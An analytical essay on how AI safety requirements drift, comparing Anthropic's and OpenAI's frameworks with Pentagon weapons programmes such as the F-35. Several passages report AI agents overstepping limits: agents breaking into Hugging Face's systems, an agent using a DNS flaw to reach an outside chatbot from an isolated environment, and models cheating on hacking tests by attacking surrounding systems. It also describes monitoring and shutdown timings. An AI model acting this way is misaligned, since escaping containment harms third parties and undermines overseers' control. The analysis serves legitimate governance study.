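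The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 percent, and it drops to 7.8 percent if one developer removes its own risk, even if the other four change nothing. OpenAI limits its adjustment to the capability area in which the rival has fallen short. This partly takes the difference into account, because a rival's careless handling of biology is no reason to relax controls on AI research.

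Even for misuse, marginal-risk arguments can be circular. If two companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that adding them would change little because attackers would use the other model. The danger remains even though both are right. OpenAI's clause rules out this situation, since two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But if a rival's safeguards rated 50 on some scale, OpenAI could still lower its own from 100 to just above 50. If other companies adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the weakest developer's.

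Marginal-risk analysis treats the risk from rivals as unavoidable, but Anthropic hopes to change what rivals do by setting an example, and Amodei says that they do copy its practices. To the extent that he is right, part of the risk from rivals depends on Anthropic's own standard, and lowering that standard would add more risk than the analysis counts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed changing competitors' behaviour more directly, through collective action among the leading companies combined with government intervention, to keep safety in step with capabilities.

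### Clauses and events that pull standards up

Anthropic's promise to try to catch up with a rival's much better safeguard has the opposite effect to an escape clause. In the model, it makes c positive when the rival is ahead, though the effect may be slow because Anthropic need not delay an AI model while it catches up.

The standard of evidence also varies. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about a rival's safeguard. For a marginal-risk analysis, Anthropic must report what it knows about competitors, but its policy sets no minimum standard of evidence. Approval by the board and the Trust may partly make up for that gap. OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard when relaxing its requirements, since it must rigorously confirm a rival's failure before using its escape clause.

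A company can also plan to raise its goals as it meets them. The Systems Thinker, a publication on systems methods, describes "soaring" goals, where an organisation raises its standard every time it meets one. Anthropic promises to set new goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap when it achieves the old ones. Whether the goals keep pace with the danger depends on how much they rise, as shown by the earlier example in which the sufficient level moved.

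OpenAI's response to the break-in by its agents in July 2026 contradicts the simple model. The incident showed that OpenAI's controls were weaker than it had thought, which in the model would have widened the gap and lowered the goal. Instead, OpenAI raised its requirements. It had previously concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It also required stronger isolation for code that models write, and some work on its Astra models stayed paused until it met the new rules. The equations leave out the possibility that poor performance changes an organization's view of what is sufficient, as it did at OpenAI.

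### What it would take to measure a and b

To estimate a and b for a real framework, a researcher would need the required and actual levels of one safeguard at several dates, on the same scale. If a company required 100 and achieved 40 one year, then required 94 and achieved 52 the next, a would be 0.1 and b would be 0.2. For theft of model weights, the researcher could rate the security required by each edition of the policy on RAND's scale and have independent testers attack the company's systems at about the same time. To estimate c, the researcher would need the same measurements for competitors.

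*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman, 2001) found that temporary staff shortages at a British bank's lending centre led to a permanent fall in service standards. The study fitted a formal model of service quality using statistical estimation, interviews, observation and archives. In *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (2002), Oliva noted that services are intangible, which makes it hard to set an objective standard for them. Safety against a catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to measure, and an AI company has no daily queue of customers who would notice a decline.

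AI companies publish their requirements but rarely publish comparable measurements of their security. Anthropic has changed any given safeguard in only a few revisions, usually in a single jump. With so few data points, many different values of a and b would fit. The researcher would also need a dated record of what the company had learned about the threat, because a goal lowered after good news about the danger follows the same path as one lowered out of fatigue. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* warns that people can easily pass off drift as a needed correction, and that clinging to an old goal for its own sake is also a mistake.

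Until someone has such data, the model shows how drift could happen but does not prove that any company's revisions happened that way. Weapons programmes leave longer records of both requirements and test results, and some of them relax a requirement after years of missing it.

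## Weapons requirements that grow first and are relaxed later

The US military often writes requirements for a weapon long before the weapon can be used. It awarded the first contract for concept versions of the F-35 fighter in 1996 and began full development in 2001. At the end of 2012, it still did not expect to decide on full-rate production until 2019, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* on the aircraft. Because the Pentagon sends these reports to Congress, outsiders can compare an old requirement with what the weapon turned out to do.

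### Who sets a weapon's requirements

The armed service that wants a weapon writes the high-level requirements. It labels the most critical ones "key performance parameters", according to *Defense Acquisition Process* (2015), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Each has a minimum value, the lowest performance the military will accept, and usually a higher desired value. The F-35A, the Air Force version, had to have a combat radius (how far it can fly out, fight and return) of at least 590 nautical miles, with a desired value of 690.

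For more than two decades, the service sent its requirements to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists mainly of the second-in-command of each service. After the council approved them, civilian acquisition officials took over and hired a company to build the weapon. If a programme could not meet a key requirement, it had to ask the council to relax it, but the programme office could propose changes to lesser specifications in the contract. A separate Pentagon testing office oversees realistic trials and reports to Congress every year. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

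Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of the joint requirements system that August. This returned the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. In a November version of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Feinberg told the council to stop, as far as the law allows, approving the services' own requirements. The council now ranks the military's main operational problems each year, and a new board recommends which solutions to fund. Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the Pentagon had formally put a detailed replacement system in place by the end of January 2026.

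Feinberg also told the services to look for ways to give acquisition officials more freedom to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology. So relaxing a requirement will probably become easier and need agreement from fewer people outside the service. The cases below come from the old system.

### Why requirements grow

GAO interviewed 12 current and former service chiefs and vice chiefs. Several of them saw requirements creep, the growth in what a weapon has to do once its programme is under way, as a key reason weapons arrive late and over budget.

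Long schedules are one reason requirements grow. Enemies acquire new weapons while a programme is under way, and engineers want to include electronics that did not exist when it started. The Navy began building its DDG 51 destroyers in the 1980s and added missile defence technology to their key requirements in 2013. That year it also added a strike capability to the key requirements for its Virginia-class submarines.

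Many of the chiefs complained that too many people in the Pentagon can influence a programme and nobody is accountable for the result. The council did little to restrain those people. In 2011, GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* found that the council neither ranked requirements by priority nor considered whether proposed programmes overlapped.

Competition for money adds to the pressure, because a service that promises an impressive weapon at a low price is more likely to get funds. GAO found that the Pentagon rewards officials for putting off learning things that might endanger a programme's funding. Several chiefs said that programme managers usually stay for only two or three years, so the person who accepts an ambitious requirement has often left by the time it causes trouble. Like someone who drafts a safety promise years in advance, that person gets credit immediately and may never have to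 deal with the consequences.

### How much creep adds to the cost

GAO checked the chiefs' complaint against the records of all 78 major programmes then under way. Only five had increased a key requirement between 2009 and 2013. Estimated development costs had grown by more than 20 percent in 17 programmes, and 13 of those, including the six with the steepest growth, reported no increase in key requirements. The six included the AIM-9X Block II missile and the MQ-9 Reaper drone, whose development estimates more than doubled.

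The auditors traced more of the trouble to the stage at which engineers turn a few broad requirements into thousands of detailed ones. The Army's Future Combat System, a set of advanced equipment for whole brigades, began with seven key performance parameters. These never changed, but engineers had derived more than 50,000 lower-level requirements from them by 2009, when the Pentagon began cancelling the programme after six years and $18 billion. The F-35's developers turned nine key parameters into about 3,600 specifications. The aircraft's operational requirements had not grown, but GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of each one had doubled since 2001.

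RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* gives requirements creep a larger role. It attributes more than two thirds of the average cost growth in 35 mature programmes to government decisions, mostly changes in quantity, requirements and schedule. Both studies drew on the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, so the difference probably lies in what they counted. GAO covered five years and counted only increases in unclassified key requirements, which leaves out any lower-level requirements that officials added. One chief told GAO's auditors that officials on an aircraft programme had created a detailed requirement that met no approved military need. This is creep in the ordinary sense, but it would not appear among GAO's five programmes.

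Even so, creep in the headline requirements can't explain most of the recent overruns. Optimism about technology is a more likely explanation. *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015), a study of six Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth, advised planners to give great weight to what earlier weapons of the same kind had cost and to be sceptical of claims that a new technology would make the next one much cheaper.

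### The F-35's range

In spring 2011 the Pentagon told Congress that it expected the F-35A to have a combat radius of 584 nautical miles, six short of the minimum. *F-35A Combat Radius May Not Meet Minimum Requirement* (2011) quotes the explanation, a new estimate of "engine bleed", the compressed air that an aircraft draws from its engine to run other systems. The figure was uncertain, and the Pentagon added that engineers had realistic ways to fit more fuel and recover the lost range.

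Early in 2012 the requirements council instead changed the calculation to assume that the F-35A would cruise at a nearly ideal altitude and speed, which saves fuel. The estimate rose to 613 nautical miles, so the aircraft met the unchanged minimum of 590. By the end of the year the Department of Defense had lowered its estimate to 603. If the new assumptions still added about 29 miles, the estimate under the old ones would have been about 574, below the minimum.

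The revised requirements are dated March 16, 2012, ten days before the Pentagon approved a new plan for the programme's cost, schedule and performance. The programme needed a new plan because its costs had grown past a legal limit and the Pentagon had withdrawn the original approval in 2010. Approving the new plan would have been awkward if the aircraft failed a key requirement.

The council's decision was still reasonable for a buyer. The shortfall was 1 percent, and an aircraft with a range of 584 miles can do nearly everything that one with a range of 590 can. But if the council thought 584 was enough, it could have lowered the minimum. It changed the flight profile instead, which left the published number alone and made the concession harder to see. Good evidence that pilots would fly this way might have justified the new profile, but news of the change came from unnamed sources rather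 than a published analysis.

The council also lengthened the take-off run allowed for the F-35B, the Marine Corps version, from 550 to 600 feet. At the end of 2012 the programme expected the aircraft to need only 544 feet, so the extra allowance may have been unnecessary.

### Slower turns and less fire protection

Further changes appeared in January 2013 in *F-35 JSF*, a report on the previous year from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). For every version of the aircraft, the programme intended to relax the specifications for the sharpest sustained turn, measured in multiples of the force of gravity (g), and for the time taken to accelerate from Mach 0.8 to Mach 1.2.

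| Version | Old sustained turn | New sustained turn | Extra time to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A (Air Force) | 5.3 g | 4.6 g | 8 seconds |
| F-35B (Marine Corps) | 5.0 g | 4.5 g | 16 seconds |
| F-35C (Navy) | 5.1 g | 5.0 g | At least 43 seconds |

The only reason DOT&E gave for these changes was the results of evaluations of the aircraft's performance and flying qualities. Those results showed what the F-35 could do, which has no bearing on how sharply a pilot needs to turn in combat, so these changes fit the definition of drift better than the change in range does. One highly experienced officer told FlightGlobal to expect "a big tactical impact", although good tactics might make up for some of the loss.

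Fire protection is closer to a safety requirement. In 2008 the F-35 programme removed several protective devices to save weight, including a shutoff valve for the aircraft's coolant, fuses for a system that uses fuel as hydraulic fluid, and fire suppression in the dry bays, which are compartments near the fuel. Later ballistic tests confirmed that hits on the coolant and the fuel-based hydraulics could start fires. An analysis cited by DOT&E found that removing the protection for these two systems made the aircraft 25 percent more vulnerable. With the fire suppression gone as well, the F-35 failed its requirement to be less vulnerable than comparable older aircraft.

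The programme went ahead without meeting that requirement, so nobody had to rewrite it. The office might consider putting the coolant valve back after a closer study of costs and benefits, but it was not reconsidering protection for the hydraulics. Weight was a serious constraint, since a heavier aircraft has less range and turns less well. In 2008 the programme gave up protection to save weight for the sake of performance. In November 2012 the F-35A was within 273 pounds of its weight limit, a margin of less than 1 percent.

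The F-35 programme sometimes redesigned parts rather than relax a requirement. Tests in 2009 showed that the system meant to prevent fuel tank explosions let too much oxygen into the tanks during critical parts of a mission, and the programme began redesigning it. DOT&E also listed about a dozen problems with the F-35B's doors and propulsion. Engineers were changing the part in nearly every case, and were on their second redesign of the lift fan's drive shaft.

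### A landing vehicle and a coastal warship

The Marine Corps wanted its Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle for carrying troops from ship to shore, to run for an average of 70 hours between serious breakdowns. In a 2006 trial, the prototypes averaged about 4.5 hours. The programme then redesigned the vehicle, and the requirement was lowered to 43.5 hours.

In the eroding-goals model, this single reduction closed about 40 percent of the gap between the goal and actual performance. But the new target was still almost ten times what the prototypes had achieved, so the military had not simply lowered the requirement to match them. The Pentagon announced in January 2011 that it would cancel the vehicle because of its cost, before the programme had shown it could meet even the lower target.

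The Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, to a lower survivability standard than its larger warships, accepting that a serious hit might put it out of action. It later lowered several of the survivability requirements further, removed some design features and said it would compensate by operating the ships differently. A less dangerous job justifies less protection if commanders keep the ship to that job, but in a war they may have no other ship to send.

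Whether a trade is justified or merely lowers protection depends mostly on who bears the loss and whether that person gets something worth more in return. The Air Force gave up a few miles of range and avoided a redesign. Reducing the F-35's fire protection puts the pilot in more danger and gives the programme room under a weight limit. The pilot benefits somewhat from better performance, but somebody needs to have compared that benefit with the added danger. DOT&E was still suggesting a more detailed comparison for the coolant valve four years after its removal.

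All of these cases are well known because the military relaxed or missed a requirement, so they can't show how often this happens. GAO counted the programmes that had raised a key requirement but published no count of those that had lowered one.

### Why growth comes early and relaxation late

While a weapon exists only on paper, adding a capability takes a few sentences. The officer who asks for it gives up nothing, and the programme may lose an ally if it refuses. Proposing a lower requirement at this stage brings no visible saving, because nobody yet knows how much the original would cost, and it makes the weapon look less worth funding.

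Once a weapon exists, raising a requirement means new parts, new tests and changes to machines already delivered, while lowering one takes only a decision and some paperwork. The Pentagon widens this difference when it starts production before it has finished testing. By November 2012, the F-35 programme had completed only about a third of its planned flight testing, yet by early 2013 it had delivered 38 production aircraft, according to the Department of Defense. Any major redesign for sharper turns would have meant modifying those aircraft or accepting a mixed fleet.

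This makes late relaxation cheap, but programmes often spend more money instead. A former chief told GAO about a combat vehicle that fell slightly short of its required speed. The programme manager could have asked for relief but requested extra funds to change the engine. Another chief described costly work on a new engine when an existing one would have met the need with a minor loss of capability. One chief was concerned that managers too often treat requirements as untouchable and don't take problems to their leaders until the problems are critical, so they miss the chance to make a sensible trade. One chief said the real problem was "cost creep", meaning that programmes keep paying more to reach the same requirement.

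These weapons programmes often kept the requirement and went over budget, which counts against any general claim that distant requirements drift toward what is achievable. Keeping the requirement was easier because Congress supplied the money. An AI company that keeps a difficult safeguard has to spend its own money and fall behind its competitors.

### Matching requirements to mature technology

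For years GAO has urged the Pentagon to check that it has the technology, money, time and people to meet a programme's requirements before committing to the programme. This is often called the knowledge-based approach, and it relies on systems engineering, which means translating a broad requirement such as range into specific ones such as the size of a fuel tank. By doing this early, engineers can discover that a requirement is too expensive while changing it still costs little.

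The approach also needs a way to judge whether a technology is ready. NASA developed a scale of technology readiness levels that runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the technology has worked in real missions. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, such as a realistic laboratory test, and at level 7 it has worked in the conditions of actual use. The auditors' standard for starting development is level 7, while the law requires roughly level 6.

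GAO has found that programmes that settle their preliminary design before starting development tend to do better than those that settle it afterwards. The early design may not be the only reason, since careful managers may also be better at everything else. The Pentagon has often started development first. Of 38 programmes whose preliminary design reviews GAO examined in 2013, only 11 held the review before development began. The other 27 held it, or planned to, an average of about two years after development began. Officials tend to support early reviews at first and then lose enthusiasm, because reviewing later lets programmes proceed and keeps the funds coming.

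The drawback of this remedy is that it allows only requirements that are already achievable. If no mature technology can meet a requirement, planners must lower it, postpone it or not start the programme. For most weapons this is tolerable, because the military can accept a shorter range now, knowing what it is buying, and improve the aircraft later. But planners cannot tell from the maturity of a technology how much range a pilot will need. If they record only the achievable requirement, the weapon will meet it in full, and nobody reading the record will see what was originally needed.

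A company could apply the same rule to AI safeguards in two ways. It could reduce the safeguard to what it can already build, or it could leave the safeguard as it is and refuse to train the model until the safeguard works, which is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023. In the second case, what is achievable affects only whether the project may start, not how much protection is enough. The auditors' logic fits the second case better, because they object to programmes that start too soon.

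### Where the comparison with AI frameworks holds and fails

Broad requirements cause similar trouble in weapons programs and AI safety. The Future Combat System's seven parameters looked manageable until engineers worked out what they involved. Anthropic's employees likewise disagreed about what ASL-3 security required against insiders. The F-35A's range requirement also closely resembles drift through interpretation, since the council kept the number the same but made it easier to reach.

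The initial growth in requirements carries over less well to AI safeguards. Officers add requirements to a weapon because they want the capabilities it will have. Hardly anyone inside an AI company gets a more attractive product by adding a security requirement, so there is less reason to expect safeguards to start out excessive. Anthropic's first policy was very demanding, but according to Karnofsky that was because the people who wrote it wanted to spur companies on and expected to revise it.

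Most weapons requirements also concern performance, and the buyer suffers if the weapon falls short. The Air Force will have to fight in an F-35 that turns less sharply, so it has a strong reason to resist the change unless it gets something in return. A weak safeguard on an AI model mostly endangers people outside the company. The F-35's fire protection is a better comparison for AI safeguards than its speed, although the pilots it protects still belong to the service buying the aircraft.

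The biggest difference between weapons programmes and AI development is who does the work. A military service asks for the weapon, a contractor builds it, and the Pentagon's testers and Congress's auditors check the result. The programme still relaxed the F-35's turning requirement, but the public learned the old value, the new value and the stated reason from an office that neither designed nor sold the aircraft. An AI company usually writes the requirement, builds the safeguard, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. If it changed the assumptions behind a security test, as the council changed the F-35A's flight profile, outsiders would depend largely on the company to tell them.

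## Three ways AI companies have left future requirements open

A company that doesn't want to guess what a future model will need can use an open requirement, a future requirement it deliberately leaves unspecified. This avoids some of the trouble with Anthropic's early policy, in which the company wrote ambitious safeguards years in advance and then had to retreat from them. But an open requirement doesn't protect anyone by itself, so its value depends on what the company must do until the requirement is specified and on who specifies it.

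AI companies have tried three approaches since 2023. Anthropic gave itself a deadline for writing its next level of safeguards. OpenAI promised to halt development of its most dangerous models until it had written safeguards for them. In 2026 Anthropic stopped listing safeguards for distant levels and asked developers to argue, once they have a model, that their safeguards are enough.

### Anthropic's deadline for defining ASL-4

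In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to define its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) one at a time, an approach it called "iterative commitments." It would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and do the same for each later level. Anthropic expected that if it wrote safeguards for every level in 2023, later experience would almost certainly prove them wrong. By waiting until ASL-3 was close, it could study models just one level below those the new rules would cover.

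To keep itself from waiting too long, Anthropic promised to have tests for ASL-4 ready before it trained its first ASL-3 model. If it fell behind, it would have to hold back a model. Its employees would still be writing rules for their own employer, but with no ASL-4 model waiting for release, a lenient definition of ASL-4 wouldn't let the company release a product right away.

A company can meet a deadline with a weak definition. Anthropic's promise, as summarized, also covered ASL-4 as a whole, but the detailed version covered only the tests that show when a model has reached it. Writing a test to identify a model that needs protection from states is much easier than working out how to provide that protection.

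Anthropic withdrew the commitment at the end of March 2025. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The explanation has some merit, because "the next level" can mean different things in different fields. A model may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon long before it can replace a researcher. But this is a reason to set a separate deadline for each field. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to write the safeguards for models that help state weapons programmes before it trained one that could help novices. The new commitment requires only a review, which Anthropic could complete without filling in the blanks in its list.

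Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. By then it had described two thresholds beyond ASL-3 and required ASL-4 security for one of them, but it had not worked out an ASL-4 standard the way it had for ASL-3. It still judged that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, so it had some way to test for that level.

Anthropic had therefore done much of what the narrow promise required but little of what the broad one did. Under the broad promise, it would have had to finish specifying ASL-4, delay Opus 4, or change its policy while the model was waiting to be released. There is no evidence that Anthropic dropped the deadline because it was about to miss it, but nothing it had learned about the danger made the deadline unnecessary. It still hadn't specified ASL-4 when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

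### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines two levels of capability. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

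OpenAI gave examples of suitable safeguards for High models in an appendix, but did not specify any for Critical models. Instead, each of the three areas it tracks has a nearly identical rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard".

This default is much harsher than Anthropic's. If Anthropic missed its deadline, it would have to hold back one kind of model, and after it withdrew the deadline, leaving the requirement undefined had no consequence. OpenAI's rule stops progress on the company's best model until the requirement is defined, so OpenAI has a strong reason to start writing early. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

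The weak point in OpenAI's halt rule is that the halt ends once the company has "specified" the safeguards, which takes much less time than building them. A separate rule partly makes up for this by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the company's leadership decides what is sufficient.

### What happened when Astra came close

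OpenAI's rule faced its first real test in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and paused some work on it |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that it would revise the framework |
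| August 28 | Restarted a large run that it had held back |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

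OpenAI paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new security controls and continued the others. By August 18, some Astra training and evaluation met the stricter requirements, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI later said its two-week training pause was a response to the break-in, so the break-in may have caused more of the delay than the Critical rule did.

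OpenAI could defend the partial pause by pointing out that it had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework requires a halt for models that have reached that level, but for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach it, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution". Alternatively, OpenAI could argue that it specified the missing requirements on August 7, because the same announcement listed new controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, better protection of the weights and monitoring of Astra's reasoning. In that case, the halt ended on the day it began. OpenAI's August announcements don't explain which reading it applied.

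By September 1, OpenAI had much better evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full administrative control of a hardened operating system.

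In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and it published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch two days later. Astra went from possibly Critical to public in 27 days. OpenAI officially declared the model Critical only once it considered the safeguards ready, so it never had a model that it had declared Critical while the safeguards were still missing. A company under pressure to avoid the halt would want events in that order. But thorough tests take weeks, and OpenAI had published its suspicion within a day when it could have kept quiet.

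### Who filled in the blank

OpenAI wrote the missing safeguards itself between the July break-in and the September 1 announcement. According to the August 18 announcement, it "defined and started implementing" the new security requirements in the weeks after the incident. It planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test what Astra could do, but this testing would not let them decide how much protection Astra needed.

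It is also unclear which staff did the work. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The safeguards improved on OpenAI's earlier ones. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left openings to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

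These results don't establish that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra failed to refuse about one in 12 jailbreak requests, leaving other layers, such as classifiers, to catch them. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. It published the scores in September but not the thresholds, so readers couldn't tell whether Astra had passed easily or narrowly, or whether its scores had influenced the thresholds. None of the three announcements between August 7 and September 1 set out a general Critical standard that would apply to the next model.

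Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, which mostly dated from 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had expected to finish the rewrite before any model became Critical, but it did not finish in time and released Astra under the old framework.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules that followed

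On September 28, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Neither decision tested the promise to halt, because by then OpenAI considered the missing requirements written. The decision on GPT-6.1 tested whether OpenAI would obey a standard it had written for itself. OpenAI did, and so did not release a planned product. This is good evidence that a standard can stop a release even when the company writes it late. The release of GPT-6.2 is harder to interpret. The model may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have changed the standard, and outsiders could tell which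 only if they knew what the standard required.

OpenAI was meanwhile finding gaps in its new safeguards. On September 20, an agent on a training task involving search found a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to block such contact. According to the company's timings, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

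In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, the teams took far longer than that rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. It has since set up a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

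On November 18, OpenAI collected its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Use by employees is much riskier, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

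These reviews apply the idea of a halt at several points in a model's life instead of once at a distant threshold. They also depend more on whether OpenAI has enough evidence than on whether it has written a particular list, which brings them closer to Anthropic's latest approach.

### An argument instead of a list

By 2026 Anthropic had decided that listing controls for future levels was too rigid, because the right controls depend on what a model can do and which defences exist by then. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, by whatever means they choose. For the most advanced systems, the argument must cover risks from users, thieves, malicious staff, and the model's own goals.

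Such an argument is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Including development is important because OpenAI's agents did their damage during evaluation and training, long before any release.

Suppose a company wants to show that nobody will cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It might claim that outside attackers can't reach the weights, that employees can't copy them unnoticed, and that anyone who did get a copy would gain little. It then needs evidence for each claim, such as the results of simulated break-ins, and has to look for routes to catastrophe that the claims don't cover. The conclusion can be much less certain than the individual claims. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true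 is only 77 percent.

OpenAI's DNS flaw shows why requiring a company to make an argument can be better than giving it a list of measures. A company told to "disconnect training from the internet" could have marked that requirement as done on September 19. If it had instead been required to argue that no model could reach the internet, it would have needed evidence that the barrier worked, and a good reviewer might have asked about DNS.

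But people can also write an argument to reach a conclusion they already hold. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

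The outcome therefore depends heavily on who judges the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where an outside authority often makes the final decision. Since the 1990s, for example, operators of British offshore oil platforms have needed the regulator to accept their safety cases before the platforms may run. Two of Anthropic's own executives normally approve its Risk Reports.

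Under the new approach, a developer no longer has to say which safeguards a future model needs, but somebody still has to decide how strong a "strong argument" must be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves someone else to set the acceptable level. Anthropic gives a hint only for theft, where it recommends about SL4.

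More importantly, the argument is only a recommendation to the industry, so Anthropic can go ahead with its most advanced models without making the argument. In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been right, but Anthropic both wrote the argument and decided that it was good enough.

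OpenAI moved in the same direction in September, when it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's.

### How the approaches compare

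| | Anthropic's deadline, 2023 to March 2025 | OpenAI's halt, from April 2025 | Anthropic's safety argument, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds before anyone defines the safeguards | The rules for the level below | A halt to development at Critical | Existing ASL-3 protections and Anthropic's own plan |
| Who writes the definition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each developer, for its own models |
| How close to launch | One level ahead, before training | In the eight weeks or so before Astra's release | Around the time of release, and sometimes after it |
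| Default if nobody writes it | Don't train the next level of model | Stay halted | Anthropic may go ahead and must report the risk |
| What happened | Anthropic withdrew the deadline before activating ASL-3 | OpenAI paused part of the work and wrote safeguards in time for release | Anthropic publishes its arguments, and METR has disputed some of them |

OpenAI's rule has the strictest default and is the only one that coincided with a pause. Anthropic's deadline would have left the most time between writing a safeguard and needing it, but Anthropic removed the deadline before it could. The safety argument is the most flexible option and requires the least of a company that can't make such an argument.

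### Knowing more and having more at stake

People who write safety requirements later can draw on events that earlier writers couldn't have known about. Before July 2026, OpenAI did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anyone who had written the missing Critical requirements in April 2025 would probably have made the same mistake. By August 2026, the people writing requirements had seen agents escape from isolation.

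Those authors also had a finished model waiting, a rival with a competing product, and no earlier text that readers could hold them to. Some invented numbers illustrate how limited knowledge and pressure combine. Suppose a strictness of 100 is sufficient. An author writing two years before launch knows little, so the standard could easily land 30 points too high or too low, but with little pressure the author aims only 5 points short on average. An author writing at launch knows more, which narrows the spread to 10 points, but aims 25 points short.

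| When the author writes | Average standard | Spread from ignorance | Typical miss | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before launch | 95 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| One year before launch | 88 | 20 | 23 | 27% |
| At launch | 75 | 10 | 27 | Less than 1% |

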